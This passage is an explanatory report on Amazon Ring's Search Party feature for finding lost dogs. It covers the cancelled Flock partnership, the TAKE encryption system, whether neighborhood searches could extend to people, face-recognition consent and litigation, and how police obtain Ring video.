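Neither percentage is a success rate. Search Party doesn't look for cats, and for those first 90 days or so only people with Ring cameras could start a search, so almost none of the 10 million pets had one. The reports in the app also include cats and found animals. If half of them were about lost dogs, the share would double to about 1 in 1,250. The useful number is the proportion of Search Parties that end with the dog at home, which Ring doesn't appear to have published.

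Ring hasn't explained how it decides which recoveries to credit to Search Party, which makes its count of 99 hard to assess. Ring's blog post from the week before the game tells three success stories, and none of them mentions the AI spotting a dog. In the first, a neighbor contacted Kurt Leichtentritt about a sighting of Lainey, though AARP's account does mention alerts. In the second, a husky named Nyx dug his way out of a yard in Wichita, Kansas. A neighbor commented on his owners' post that someone had appeared on their Ring camera with a similar dog, and the owners had Nyx back within 15 minutes of posting. In the third, a neighbor saw a Labrador named Truffle twice and phoned his family. As Ring tells them, all three recoveries could have happened with an ordinary post in Neighbors.

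Amazon's announcement gives the better example of Chris, a camera owner in Lehigh Acres, Florida, who helped get a missing dog home after he got an alert that his camera might have recorded it. He said that people who don't read the neighborhood posts have no reason to check their cameras every time something runs past. Search Party supplements a lost-dog post by alerting those people, and it evidently works at least some of the time.

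No later total seems to be public. After the Flock cancellation, AARP still reported one reunion a day. At the original rate, Search Party would have reunited roughly 430 dogs with their owners by early December 2026. The real number could well be higher, because in February Amazon opened the feature to people without Ring cameras.

The feature can still be useful to someone whose dog is missing, despite the low count. Julie Castle runs Best Friends Animal Society, a Ring partner that works with 6,000 shelters and rescue groups. She told AARP that about 70 percent of lost dogs stay within a few blocks of home, where a neighbor's camera might see them. Many shelters are nearly full and may hold an animal for only three to five days, so she considers it "a big win" if a dog never has to go to one. In response to people who recommend microchips, she said that not every shelter has the right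 reader.

Evelyn Ackley, who runs the volunteers at a shelter in Clifton, New Jersey, has never worked directly with Ring. She worries that the AI will confuse one golden retriever with another and give families false hope. She said she would still join "in a hot minute" if it were a program she could opt into with her Ring camera.

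## What Ring changed and what it kept

Ring made two substantial changes in 2026. On February 12, four days after the Super Bowl, it canceled its planned link with Flock Safety. On August 26, it announced an encryption system that limits how long the company can unlock its customers' videos. Ring kept Search Party, along with the facial recognition and police request features that critics had objected to. The new encryption matters more than the Flock cancellation because it limits what Ring can do with recordings on its own servers. But it probably won't stop Search Party from searching for dogs, and Ring only began rolling it out in the fall.

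### The end of the Flock deal

The Flock link would have given police another way to use Community Requests, with Flock verifying and logging each request. According to Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* (2026), the outside company in such an arrangement also handles the footage that owners choose to send. Axon already helped Ring run the system, but Flock could have brought in many more police departments, because about three times as many departments own its license plate readers as take part in Community Requests.

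Cancelling the Flock deal did not change Search Party, the feature for finding lost dogs, because it didn't use Flock's systems. The link between Ring and Flock had never launched, and Ring says it never carried any customer's video. Critics had stopped something that might have become important, but camera owners would not have noticed a difference.

Ring said in its statement that the integration would have taken more time and resources than expected, and didn't mention the ad. The explanation is believable, since the two companies still hadn't launched the link four months after announcing it, and joining two firms' computer systems often takes longer than planned. But it doesn't explain why Ring made its decision that week. Critics had been attacking the Flock plan since October without visible effect. Then the ad drew a huge audience's attention to Ring, the most hostile comments about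 the company focused on Flock, and the deal ended within days.

Both explanations could be true. A project that needs extra engineering looks much less worthwhile when it also brings terrible publicity. Ring could also give up Flock easily, because Axon could still support Community Requests. Senator Markey's letter of February 11 probably mattered less than the public anger, since he mainly demanded that Ring end facial recognition, which it kept.

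Gizmodo, like most outlets, reports that the cancellation followed the backlash. The evidence that the backlash caused it is mainly the timing, and nobody inside either company seems to have given a public account of the decision. Still, Ring probably wouldn't have canceled the deal without the backlash, which very likely determined the timing too. The backlash doesn't seem to have changed Ring's mind about working with the police.

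### What stayed

Ring kept Search Party, its default setting, Familiar Faces, Community Requests and the partnership with Axon.

Gizmodo still described Search Party as a current feature in late August. Ring doesn't appear to have announced any change to the default, so camera owners presumably still take part unless they switch it off. Ring could have made Search Party opt-in without waiting for a law like the one proposed in New York, and that would have directly answered the complaint about consent. But it would also have left the feature with far fewer cameras to search, which would have made it a bigger concession than dropping Flock.

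Familiar Faces is now one of a growing number of paid AI features from Ring. TechRepublic's *Ring's New TAKE Encryption Deletes Video Keys Without Giving Up AI Features* lists it alongside Video Search and alerts for unusual events, and reports that Ring renamed its AI Pro subscription Ring Pro in 2026. On the day Amazon announced the new encryption, which limits Ring's access to old footage, it also announced an expansion of Video Descriptions, which uses AI to write short accounts of what a camera has recorded.

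Community Requests is still operating, and owners can use it to send recordings to a local public safety agency, according to Ring's technical paper on the new encryption. Gizmodo reported in August that Axon remained a partner, and Fight for the Future was still objecting to the partnership in the fall. EFF's February post on the ad, *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer* (2026), treated Ring's deals with Axon and Flock as parts of the same problem because both helped bring Ring cameras into "police intelligence networks."

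If the objection is to police getting video from Ring owners, canceling the Flock partnership changed little, since police can still ask owners for it. People who were mainly worried about ICE had more reason to welcome the cancellation, given the reports of searches on Flock's network on ICE's behalf. But Axon, another Ring partner, has its own dealings with the border authorities.

The one change Siminoff promised to Ring's advertising was to use fewer maps. It is hard to say whether the company has kept that promise, but its August announcement of the new encryption did have a different emphasis from the Super Bowl ad. The ad showed a whole neighborhood of cameras coming on together, while the announcement was about one customer, who holds the keys to her own house and decides who may borrow them.

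### How the new encryption works

Encryption scrambles a video so that only someone with the right key, a secret piece of data, can watch it. Ring already encrypted customers' videos on the way to its servers and in storage. But with this default encryption, Ring's cloud services could open the videos, and the company kept the keys. The new system, Throw Away the Key Encryption (TAKE), gives Ring a copy of the keys for 24 hours.

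Ring described the design in a technical paper, *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026). The company's newer cameras encrypt every frame of video before sending it to Ring, and they switch to a new key every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Someone who stole one key could unlock no more than five minutes of video from one camera.

The camera shares an encryption group with the owner's phone and any other devices she has enrolled. Each member can work out the same keys from a shared secret, so the camera doesn't need to send the key along with the video. Under TAKE, the group has an extra member that represents Ring's cloud. This member can work out keys to the video, but it can't add devices to the group or change its rules.

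Ring's software now has to analyze the video to tell the owner whether a person or an animal moved. The secrets behind Ring's keys are in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of Amazon's cloud that has no permanent storage and that employees can't log in to. The alert software requests the key for those five minutes of video. If the owner's settings allow the request, the enclave releases the key, and the software unlocks the video, analyzes it and wipes the key from memory. Other features can get the same key during the rest of the day.

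Around the same time on Tuesday, the key passes the 24-hour limit. Ring's system runs the secret behind the key through a mathematical function that is practically impossible to reverse, saves the result and discards the original. Ring keeps no backups of the database that holds these secrets. The scrambled video remains on its servers, but the company can no longer unlock it.

When the owner decides to watch the clip the following Monday, her phone can still work out the key. It sends Ring a copy so that Ring can adjust the video to suit her internet connection. This key may cover more than five minutes of the recording, so that she can skip around in it. Ring discards the key after processing, and her phone unlocks the video and plays it. According to Ring, its cloud can't take a key from a phone, and the app sends one only in response to an action the customer has chosen.

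In its public announcement, Ring compares this to lending a handyman a house key "only for as long as the job takes." The comparison fits the second Monday, when Ring borrows a key from the owner's phone for one task, but not the first 24 hours, when Ring keeps its copy whether or not there is a task to do. The announcement doesn't mention the 24 hours, so a customer who read only the announcement could easily think Ring deletes each key as soon as it has sent an alert.

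TAKE would still have made a large difference in a case like Nancy Guthrie's, in which Google's engineers recovered leftover video. If a Ring camera had recorded the same scene under TAKE, engineers might have found the leftover file, but after the first day they couldn't have unlocked it with anything Ring held. Investigators would have needed one of the owner's devices or another way of recovering her keys. For people who worry that companies never really delete anything, this protection is better than a promise to erase files, because a company can't view a leftover file without the key.

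The owner takes on some risk in return. If she loses her phone, she can get her keys back from a cloud backup or with a 12-word passphrase, among other methods. On compatible cameras, she can also recover them over a local connection by standing near the camera with a new phone. But if every method fails, her old recordings can't be recovered, because Ring has no copy of the keys.

### Comparing the three kinds of encryption

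End-to-end encryption, which Ring has offered since 2021, removes the company's cloud from the group, so Ring never receives a key. With TAKE, Ring can still decrypt video temporarily when one of its features needs it, which CyberInsider identifies as TAKE's main privacy tradeoff.

| | Old default | TAKE | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Ring unlock a new recording? | Yes | Yes, for features active on the account | No |
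| Can Ring unlock it a week later? | Yes | Only if the owner's app sends a key | No |
| Do Video Search and Video Descriptions work? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the owner give family members access to the camera? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can older cameras use it? | Yes | Yes, but Ring encrypts the video after receiving it | No |

The last row matters to owners of older cameras. Some models can't do the new encryption themselves, so Ring's servers apply it when the video arrives. Ring says the result is the same. The 24-hour deadline is the same, but owners of these models have to trust Ring's servers with their video before the servers encrypt it. These models also don't support end-to-end encryption, so their owners can't follow Fight for the Future's advice to turn it on.

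For everyone else, end-to-end encryption has two drawbacks that explain why campaigners care so much about the default. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* says it is "buried behind a non-default setting" that most people won't know about, and that turning it on disables most of the camera's features. TAKE avoids both drawbacks because owners will keep their alerts and, once it becomes the default, won't have to find it in a menu.

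TAKE, the new encryption, doesn't protect copies of clips that an owner shares, such as a possible match posted in Neighbors or a recording sent to the police. Ring says the recipient's own security applies to video sent outside the company. TAKE therefore doesn't stop local police from giving ICE a clip they received from an owner, a possibility that worried many people in February.

### Can Ring still search for dogs?

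Ring doesn't mention Search Party in its technical paper, but it says that TAKE preserves "the full set of Ring features" and that Ring's software can use the keys for object detection, the kind of analysis needed to search for a dog. Search Party therefore almost certainly works under TAKE, at least on recent recordings.

Ring may use its keys only for features that are active on a customer's account, but Ring decides which features are active at first. Search Party is on by default, so it presumably counts as active even for an owner who has never heard of it. Mozilla similarly complains that new doorbells come with an automatic 30-day trial of Ring's AI subscription, and so start sending footage for processing before the owner has made an informed choice. TAKE makes Ring follow the owner's settings more strictly, including settings she didn't choose.

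After 24 hours, Ring would need a key from the camera owner's phone, which sends one only when the owner does something that requires it. A neighbor's post about a missing dog doesn't make the phone send a key. If Ring keeps to its own design, a search should reach back only one day through other people's recordings. Under the old default, the encryption didn't stop Ring from searching everything its customers had stored, which can go back 180 days.

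A one-day limit would do little harm in the search for most lost dogs, because an old sighting isn't much help in finding an animal that has kept moving. A family that came home from a weekend away to find the dog gone might lose some useful footage. The limit would matter far more if Ring, or someone with power over Ring, wanted to trace a person's movements over several months. The limit is probably the most valuable thing TAKE does about the neighborhood network in the ad, although Ring hasn't advertised it that way.

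This protection may have a gap. Ring's paper is about video and doesn't explain how long the company keeps the information its software extracts from a video during the first day. For example, a written description of a clip could still be searchable after Ring has deleted the clip's key. Similarly, the deletion of video keys after one day doesn't establish when Ring deletes the face profiles created by Familiar Faces.

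### A victory or a speed bump?

Fight for the Future called TAKE a victory for campaigners and "a big security improvement." But two weeks after the announcement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Cold TAKE* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) said that the system "might technically add a speed bump" for anyone trying to get full video but falls far short of the privacy people should demand from security cameras.

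The two groups disagree less than these verdicts suggest. Fight for the Future compared TAKE with Ring's old default, which it clearly improves on, while EFF compared it with the privacy it thinks camera owners deserve. Neither group thinks a 24-hour window is good enough. When Ring first introduced end-to-end encryption, EFF called it a necessary step and said Ring should make it the default, which Fight for the Future now wants too.

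Ring's own paper provides some support for EFF's low opinion. Most of the automatic analysis happens on the first day, so TAKE does little to limit what Ring's AI can learn from a new recording. The enclave guards the secrets from which Ring derives the keys, but the software that unlocks and analyzes the video runs outside it. Ring says it is "exploring" a stricter design in which keys would go only to software that also runs inside an enclave. Until Ring builds that, the safety of new recordings depends partly on its ordinary services working as described.

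In answer to some of this criticism, Ring says that each service can get keys only for the task its feature performs, that the enclave releases nothing to altered software, and that automated alarms monitor every release. If that is right, an employee couldn't simply open a customer's video out of curiosity, as the FTC said one had done thousands of times before 2023. Fight for the Future would then be going too far in saying that Ring employees "will have access" to recordings during the first day.

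But the rules that restrict Ring's access are in software that Ring writes and can change. The enclave checks that it is running the version Ring has approved. Customers get a log of which devices have joined or left their encryption group, which would reveal an attempt to add a stranger's phone but doesn't show each time Ring uses a key. Ring's paper doesn't cite an outside audit, which would help given the company's history with customers' videos.

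The sharpest factual dispute is over police access to footage. According to Gizmodo, Ring says on its privacy page that it can respond to a valid legal demand about a TAKE customer only with "non-video information," such as basic subscriber details. A spokesperson said Ring would also hand over the video files in encrypted form. Fight for the Future says police will still have a window to request footage. Ring's position is easy to believe after the first day, because it no longer has the keys. During the first day, Ring's software can still use the keys, so the company's claim depends on the rules it has written for that software. Whether a court could make Ring change those rules is a legal question.

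TAKE is a considerable obstacle to accessing old recordings but not much of one for new recordings. An owner who wants protection from the moment her camera starts recording still needs end-to-end encryption, which means giving up the features it disables.

### Did the ad lead to TAKE?

Amazon didn't connect TAKE to the Super Bowl ad. In the announcement, Ring said only that it was "constantly listening to what matters most to our customers," which may or may not refer to the backlash. But Engadget's *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns* presented the system as a response to some of Ring's privacy problems, and Gizmodo mentioned the ad and the Flock cancellation.

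Ring was under pressure over encryption years before the ad. Markey had asked Amazon to make end-to-end encryption the default in 2022. In January 2026, a few weeks before the game, EFF launched "Encrypt It Already," a campaign that urged six technology companies, including Ring, to do more with end-to-end encryption. Ring announced TAKE six and a half months after the Super Bowl. That is a short time to design such a system and make it work with cameras already installed, even if Ring could build on its existing end-to-end encryption, so the work may well have started before February. The backlash could have given the project more money or a higher priority, but there is no public evidence that it did.

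Ring's motives are also not entirely clear, but TAKE suits its business. It lets the company tell customers that only they hold lasting keys, while preserving the AI features that Ring sells by subscription. Default end-to-end encryption would have disabled many of those features and kept Search Party from working in most homes.

Ring began rolling out TAKE in phases in September. It notifies customers when they can enroll, and TAKE will become the default only after it has reached everyone. The announcement gave no completion date, according to PPC Land's *ring drops its copy of video keys as take becomes default*. Ring doesn't appear to have published how many customers have TAKE so far. Some features and recovery methods will arrive as the rollout proceeds, so the first people to enroll may not get everything described in the technical paper.

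Even for owners who have enrolled, the change applies only to new recordings, and older videos keep the encryption they had when they were recorded. If an owner enrolled at the end of September and saves her videos for 180 days, Ring can still open some of her older recordings until late March 2027.

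## Could a search for dogs become a search for people?

Ring usually answers this question by describing what Search Party does now, while its critics mostly worry about what it could do later, so they could both be right. Search Party almost certainly doesn't look for people now, but Ring could build a version that did, mostly from software it already has. It's harder to say whether Ring intends to. In October 2025, Siminoff told his staff that he expected Search Party to lead to something that would fight crime, but he didn't say what.

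### What Search Party can find now

Ring tells customers on the web page *Be a hero in your neighborhood* that Search Party "does not use AI to identify pet owners or people." In the week of the Super Bowl, The Verge asked Ring spokesperson Emma Daniels about tracking people, and she said that Ring's features "are not capable of that today," according to Janjevic (2026), in *Ring cuts surveillance firm ties amid Super bowl ad outcry*.

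Independent reporting partly supports Ring. Consumer Reports describes two uses for the feature, lost dogs and wildfires, and mentions searches for people only as something privacy groups fear. A reviewer can confirm that the app has no button for finding a person, but can't see what the matching software on Ring's servers would do with a person's photo. An outside auditor could find out by running photos of people through the software and reading the log of past searches.

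Some critics have overstated what the feature does. The Blaze's *Leaked founder email says the quiet part out loud* (2026) said Ring can tap into the live feeds of every camera on a block. According to Ring, Search Party works only on saved videos.

### How software matches a dog or a face

Ring doesn't appear to have published the details of its dog matcher, but image-matching systems usually work similarly. The software finds the animal in a frame and crops the picture around it. A neural network then turns the crop into a long list of numbers that summarizes how the animal looks. Engineers train the network on many photos until it produces similar lists for pictures of the same dog and dissimilar ones for different dogs. To look for Milo, the software would compare the list for his photo with the list for every dog that nearby cameras had recorded, and flag any close matches.

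The lost-pet service Petco Love Lost uses a "similarity" model of this kind. AARP reports that the model compares each lost pet with about a quarter of a million others by coat pattern, color, markings and facial features. The service's chief product officer, Aaron Klein, says this narrows the search to "five or six or seven animals," which people can then check themselves.

Face recognition follows the same steps, with a face in place of the dog. Perez (2026), in *Ring founder details the camera company's 'intelligent assistant' era*, describes Search Party's AI as a sort of "facial recognition for dogs." The two systems differ mainly in what the network is trained to recognize. A network trained to tell dogs apart by their fur won't be much good at telling people apart by their faces, so Ring couldn't use Search Party to find people just by giving it a different photo. It would need a second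 network, which it already has in Familiar Faces.

### What Ring would have to join together

Ring's existing features already include software that finds people and software that searches many homes, but not in the same product:

| Feature | What it looks for | Whose recordings it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Smart alerts | People, vehicles or packages | The camera owner's |
| Smart Video Search | Anything the owner describes, including people | The camera owner's |
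| Familiar Faces | Faces the owner has saved | The camera owner's |
| Search Party | A dog that someone has reported lost | Those of many neighbors |

EFF predicted in February that Ring could eventually combine Familiar Faces with neighborhood searches. Engadget's *Ring could be planning to expand Search Party feature beyond dogs* made the same connection and said the result could be "a very powerful surveillance tool."

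To build it, Ring would have to let someone attach a face to a post, then measure the faces in recordings from every camera taking part. That is a bigger step than it sounds, because Familiar Faces is off until an owner turns it on and Ring doesn't offer it everywhere. Where it is on, though, the software has to measure strangers' faces too, since it can't otherwise tell that they aren't on the owner's list. (That is the subject of the class action described by Hale (2026), in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent*.)

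Searching a neighborhood for a person would also produce far more false matches than recognizing visitors at one door. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two faces once in every 10,000 comparisons. A doorbell that checks each visitor against 20 saved faces would misidentify about one visitor in 500, which its owner could tolerate. But a search that compared one missing person with 200 passersby on each of 500 cameras would make 100,000 comparisons and produce about ten false matches. Such errors are more serious for people than for dogs because a false alert about a suspect could send the police to the wrong person, not just waste a neighbor's time.

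Distance also makes people harder to identify. A doorbell camera gets a good view of someone standing in front of it, but a person on the far sidewalk may be a small blur with no visible face.

Searching by description would avoid some of these problems. The Verge's *Ring’s video history search is super handy for tracking my cat* reports that Smart Video Search lets owners search their own recordings for things like "a kid riding a bike yesterday" or a red sweater. Ring could run the same kind of search on a whole neighborhood's recordings, as it now does for dogs. A search for anyone in a red sweater would turn up too many people in a city, but perhaps only one on a few streets in a single afternoon. Neither this search nor the ACLU's example of a search for political T-shirts would need face scans.

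There is little doubt that Ring could build a search for people, but nothing here shows that it has. Only a test could show how well one would work. The strongest technical limit is encryption, either end-to-end or, for most video more than a day old, TAKE.

### The leaked email

On February 18, ten days after the Super Bowl, 404 Media published parts of an email Siminoff had sent to all Ring employees in early October 2025, soon after the company announced Search Party. He wrote that the foundation Ring had created with the feature, "first for finding dogs," would become one of its most important pieces of technology. He said employees could now see a future in which Ring was able to "zero out crime in neighborhoods." There were "so many things to do to get there," but for the first time Ring had the chance to finish what it had started. Tuohy (2026) reports in *Ring’s AI-powered Search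 Party won’t stop at finding lost dogs* that Ring confirmed Siminoff wrote the email.

404 Media took the word "first" in the email to indicate a plan to expand the feature. The Blaze was more certain, writing that "we know this for a fact" and that Ring could be searching for real people "in a year or so." Engadget pointed out that this was just an email and didn't necessarily indicate a plan.

Ring gave its fullest answer to 404 Media and TechRadar. A spokesperson said Siminoff was speaking broadly about how features that customers control might one day work together to make communities safer, not revealing a specific plan. "No single feature is designed to 'zero out crime,'" the spokesperson said, adding that Ring builds each tool for a particular purpose, with privacy in mind, and leaves the decision about sharing "firmly in the customer's hands, not ours." The spokesperson also repeated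 Ring's assurance that the dog search doesn't track people. Siminoff writes these emails knowing they may leak, as had happened before.

This is a reasonable answer to The Blaze, but Ring didn't say that it would never search for people. Android Authority reported that Ring said the remarks didn't mean it planned to expand into tracking people, which goes further than Ring's statement to TechRadar. The point about no "single feature" is also weak, because critics fear several features working together, and Ring itself explained the email in those terms. Daniels had been more forthcoming the week before, when she told The Verge that Ring doesn't comment on its road maps but that she had "no knowledge or indication that we're building features like that at this point."

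Tuohy noted that dogs and wildfires don't cause crime, and asked what would help Ring "zero out crime." Siminoff had already discussed that goal publicly, telling The Verge that same October that AI could help his cameras achieve it. He later explained that they could alert owners to anomalies instead of sending dozens of unimportant notifications. Some of that work wouldn't require searching for anyone in particular.

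But an alert about something odd on one porch doesn't depend on Search Party, which added the ability to search many homes at once. Siminoff singled out Search Party in the email as the foundation, so the most natural reading is that he hoped Ring would one day search a neighborhood for something connected with a crime, such as a suspect, a car or a stolen package.

Ring could do that by combining Search Party with Community Requests. Pogue explains that Community Requests uses no AI, so owners who want to answer a police request now have to look through their own recordings. Ring could have software find the likely clips and then ask each owner whether to send them. Siminoff evidently sees Community Requests as a way to solve serious crimes. Engadget reports that he suggested in an earlier staff email that it could have helped catch the killer of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The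 combination would also fit everything Ring has said about customers deciding what to share. There is no public evidence that Ring is working on it, and only internal documents of the kind Krishnamoorthi requested could show whether anyone there has planned it.

### Wildfires, cats and missing people

Ring has already extended Search Party from dogs to fires with a feature called Fire Watch. Siminoff got the idea from the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, which destroyed the garage where he had built Ring. According to Perez, customers can share footage of a major fire with Watch Duty, a nonprofit that monitors fires, and AI checks it for smoke, flames and embers. Watch Duty can then make a better map for deciding where to send firefighters. Consumer Reports says that a new wildfire report triggers an automatic scan of every available Ring camera in the neighborhood, but owners choose whether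 to share what it finds.

Fire Watch shows that Ring can have its camera network look for something new and include owners by default. Ring could introduce a search for people the same way, though detecting fires brings it no closer to recognizing people.

Ring has taken longer to extend Search Party to cats. When the company announced the feature in 2025, ChannelNews' *Ring’s New Pet-Finding Tech* reported that support for cats and other pets would follow in 2026. Tom's Guide's *Ring will help you find a lost dog* reported that Ring gave no update on them when it opened the feature to people without cameras in February. As of August, Ring's page still offered searches only for dogs. Gil (2026) reported in *Amazon's New Ring Security Cameras Can Fly Around Your House* that the company's big launch on November 10 was a $250 drone that flies around inside homes and a $1,000 roving robot.

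Ring doesn't appear to have extended Search Party to cats or people since the ad. The delay with cats is a small reason to doubt The Blaze's guess that a search for people would come in a year or so, because cats would be much easier to add, both technically and politically. The delay is weaker evidence of what Ring wants in the long run, since the backlash may have made this a bad year to expand the feature.

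Siminoff told Pogue that a feature like Search Party could help find missing children, or people with dementia who have wandered off. He mentioned Silver Alerts, the public notices about missing older people, and said a search would make particular sense in cold places like Minnesota, where getting lost is dangerous. As with dogs, camera owners would choose whether to send a clip to the family. But he said Ring was "not at all actively working on it" and would first have to think about unintended consequences.

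Ring already helps with such cases in a less automated way. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children partnered with Ring in 2019 to reach more people through the Neighbors app, and the center credited a post there with helping to bring home a young teenager in Albuquerque. Users read those posts and watch for the missing child, but no software searches their recordings.

If Search Party could look for people, a man whose wife had left him could report her missing, post her photo and wait for the neighbors' cameras to find her. Ring's rule that a search must stay near the poster's home wouldn't help much if she were staying a few streets away. Ring could let only the police start a search for a person. That would make it harder for the husband to misuse the system, but it would also let the police search the whole neighborhood, which is what many critics feared.

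To reassure people, Ring could promise in its terms of service never to search multiple customers' recordings for a person. The FTC can treat a company's broken promise to consumers as a deceptive practice, so this would be stronger than a spokesperson's assurance about what Ring is building "at this point." Ring doesn't seem to have made such a promise. To do so, it would have to rule out searches for missing children and people with dementia, or make an exception for them and explain who could use it.

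## Whose consent counts, and what can police obtain?

Ring's claim that camera owners are in control is true of sharing clips, but Ring searches their recordings for dogs without asking them first, and the people in those recordings have almost no say. Police can get video from Ring's system in three ways, only one of which requires the owner's agreement. There is no public evidence that Ring video has reached ICE, but you couldn't tell from Ring's published figures if it had.

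### What owners agree to

Ring assures owners that "nothing is shared automatically," but a report of a missing dog triggers a search "without asking your permission each time," according to Consumer Reports' *Ring Privacy and Security Settings You Should Check Right Now*.

An owner has to change the setting to stop the searches. Krishnamoorthi's count of six steps matches Ring's instructions: open the app, tap the menu, tap Control Center, select Search Party, disable the search for lost pets, and disable Fire Watch. The last step turns off a different feature, so stopping the dog searches takes four taps once the app is open. Engadget's *Here's how to disable Ring's creepy Search Party feature* calls the process "fairly easy," which is fairer than Krishnamoorthi's complaint that the design is confusing, though it is harder for an owner to know that there is something to turn off.

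Nobody outside Ring seems to know how many owners have opted out. Biometric Update's *Ring Super Bowl ad sparks backlash over AI camera surveillance* reports privacy advocates' argument that many people rarely review their settings, so an opt-out feature can quietly spread across whole neighborhoods. This is plausible, but the article gives no figures, and Ring doesn't appear to have published any. Ring must have the number, since its software has to leave those owners' cameras out of searches. But even a very high participation rate would be hard to interpret, because the feature is on both for owners who love it and for owners who have never heard of it.

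Ring treats Familiar Faces differently from Search Party. Before an owner turns on Familiar Faces, the app may prompt her to read and consent to the use of Ring's "Pro" features, according to Ring's help page *Familiar Faces*. Ring therefore already has a way to ask for permission, and could ask owners in the same way before searching their recordings for a neighbor's dog.

The company could defend the difference by saying that face recognition involves biometric data, while a dog search reveals nothing to the neighbors unless the camera owner decides to share a clip. That suggests the search does the owner little harm, but it doesn't show that she consented to it.

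### A visitor who wants her face deleted

Camera owners can change a setting. Amazon's reply to Markey leaves them responsible for getting any consent the law requires from everyone else, but they are unlikely to ask visitors such as couriers.

Familiar Faces works only at short range, which limits how many people it affects. Ring says its newer cameras can recognize a face from up to 9 to 13 feet away, and many older ones from about 6 feet. That covers a porch but not most suburban sidewalks. On a street of row houses, where front doors open almost onto the sidewalk, passersby could come within range.

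Suppose a woman walks down such a street and passes close to ten front doors, each with a newer Ring camera and Familiar Faces turned on. If every camera captures her face clearly, each of the ten customers' accounts will have a profile of her face. Two of the owners know her and save her name, while she stays in the other eight libraries as a "New Face."

If she never comes back, Ring deletes the eight unnamed profiles after 30 days. Ring's help page and Amazon's letter now give the same limit, though Ring had earlier given EFF a longer one. The two named profiles stay until the camera owners delete them or their cameras go 180 days without recognizing anyone at all, which won't happen in a house where people come and go.

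If she wants her face deleted sooner, Amazon says in its letter that she should contact the owner of each device. She can't tell from the street which cameras have the feature turned on, so she has to ask at all ten houses, and each visit puts her in front of a camera again. Deleting a profile doesn't stop Ring from detecting the same person later, so even if all ten owners delete hers after she leaves, the cameras can add her again when she next walks past. If she takes this route every week, the 30 days will never run out.

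People who live with the owner don't have much more control, because only the account holder can manage the face library. A spouse or roommate with shared access to the camera sees the names in alerts but can't delete their own profile.

Ring has a decent reason for not offering to delete a person's face data from every account at once. Ring's *Introducing Familiar Faces* says that face data "stays private to your account." The company also told EFF that it would be technically unable to list every camera that had detected a particular person, even if police demanded it. To remove the woman from all ten accounts, Ring would have to search them all for her face, which is close to what critics fear most.

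But Ring could avoid much of the problem by storing less. Although its software has to measure strangers' faces, Ring doesn't have to keep the measurements for 30 days. It keeps them so that owners can name the faces later, which is convenient for owners but doesn't benefit the strangers.

### Where the law requires consent

Ring doesn't offer Familiar Faces, its face recognition feature, in Illinois, Texas, Quebec or Portland, Oregon. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before they scan someone's face, and it lets people sue companies that don't. Texas requires notice and consent, but only its attorney general can enforce the law. Portland bars private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, and Quebec requires express consent for biometric identification. Ring can't easily get a written release from everyone who approaches a doorbell, so the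 practical way to comply with a law like Illinois's is to leave the feature out.

Other camera companies have set different limits. Wyze offers a similar feature called Friendly Faces, and Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* covers the version on Nest cameras.

| Company | No face recognition | Limited face recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | Illinois, Texas, Portland, Quebec | None listed |
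| Wyze | Illinois | California, Colorado, Connecticut, New York City, Oregon, Quebec, Texas, Utah, Virginia, Washington |
| Google Nest | Illinois | None listed |

All three companies stay out of Illinois, where ordinary people can sue. Elsewhere, Wyze is much more cautious than Ring, which suggests that the law in places like Virginia and Washington is at least uncertain. Wyze may just want to avoid lawsuits, so its caution doesn't show that Ring is breaking the law.

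EFF asked Ring whether it would offer the feature in the roughly 16 states whose laws require companies to get opt-in consent before processing sensitive data. Ring again replied that customers should use its products lawfully. That answer is weak because those laws mainly regulate companies rather than households, and Ring matches the faces on its own servers.

### The class action

Charles Sigwalt of Virginia sued Amazon and Ring on June 1, 2026, in the federal court for the Western District of Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters. He says that Familiar Faces collected his face data without his knowledge when he visited friends and relatives. He proposed to represent everyone in the United States whose face data the feature had collected, with a separate subclass for Virginia. The complaint in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* makes six claims:

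1. Ring broke Virginia's consumer protection law by collecting biometric data without consent;
2. it used people's pictures for trade without their written permission;
3. it examined identifying information without authority, which Virginia's computer crimes law forbids;
4. it intruded on their privacy;
5. it was negligent with their data;
6. it unjustly profited from that data.

The first claim relies partly on Virginia's data privacy act, which requires consent to use biometric data. But only the state's attorney general can enforce that act, and its definition of biometric data excludes data generated from a photograph or video. Ring could argue that this exclusion covers face profiles made from doorbell footage.

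Sigwalt may also have trouble showing what he lost. The complaint puts the value of a person's face data at between $20 and $134 and compares Ring's use of it to the unauthorized use of a patent. Most people have never tried to sell a scan of their face, so a court may find it hard to treat this as lost income. The privacy claim seems more natural, since a person who visits a friend expects the friend to recognize him but doesn't expect a company to measure his face and store the result. (As evidence of American attitudes, the complaint cites a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which is British and surveyed people in Britain.)

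The plaintiffs say in their complaint that Ring's records can identify the members of the class, but Ring told EFF that it couldn't list the cameras that had captured a given face. Many class members will be hard to find if that is true, but if the plaintiffs are right, Ring can trace people across accounts better than it has admitted.

Prenon (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Ring Doorbell Hit With $5 Million Lawsuit Over Facial Recognition Feature* that Amazon declined to comment. The $5 million in the headline is the threshold for bringing this kind of class action in federal court, and the damages would far exceed it, according to the complaint.

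The plaintiffs soon amended their complaint, MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring* (2026) reported on June 8. Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs, now lists the case as active under the name *Ortega v. Amazon.com Inc.*, before Judge Kymberly K. Evanson. There doesn't appear to have been a ruling on the claims or a settlement. Google also faces litigation over face recognition in its doorbells, according to *This Popular Video Doorbell Feature Is Leading To Lawsuits* (Hawkins, 2026).

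If the plaintiffs win, Ring could be forced to change or withdraw Familiar Faces nationwide. A win wouldn't stop Search Party, which the original complaint doesn't challenge and which Ring says doesn't measure faces.

### Three ways police can get video

| Route | Who decides? | Does the owner find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Community Requests | The owner | Yes, she chooses the clips |
| Search warrant or other court order | A court | Usually, before Ring hands over the video |
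| Emergency request | Ring | Usually, but only afterward |

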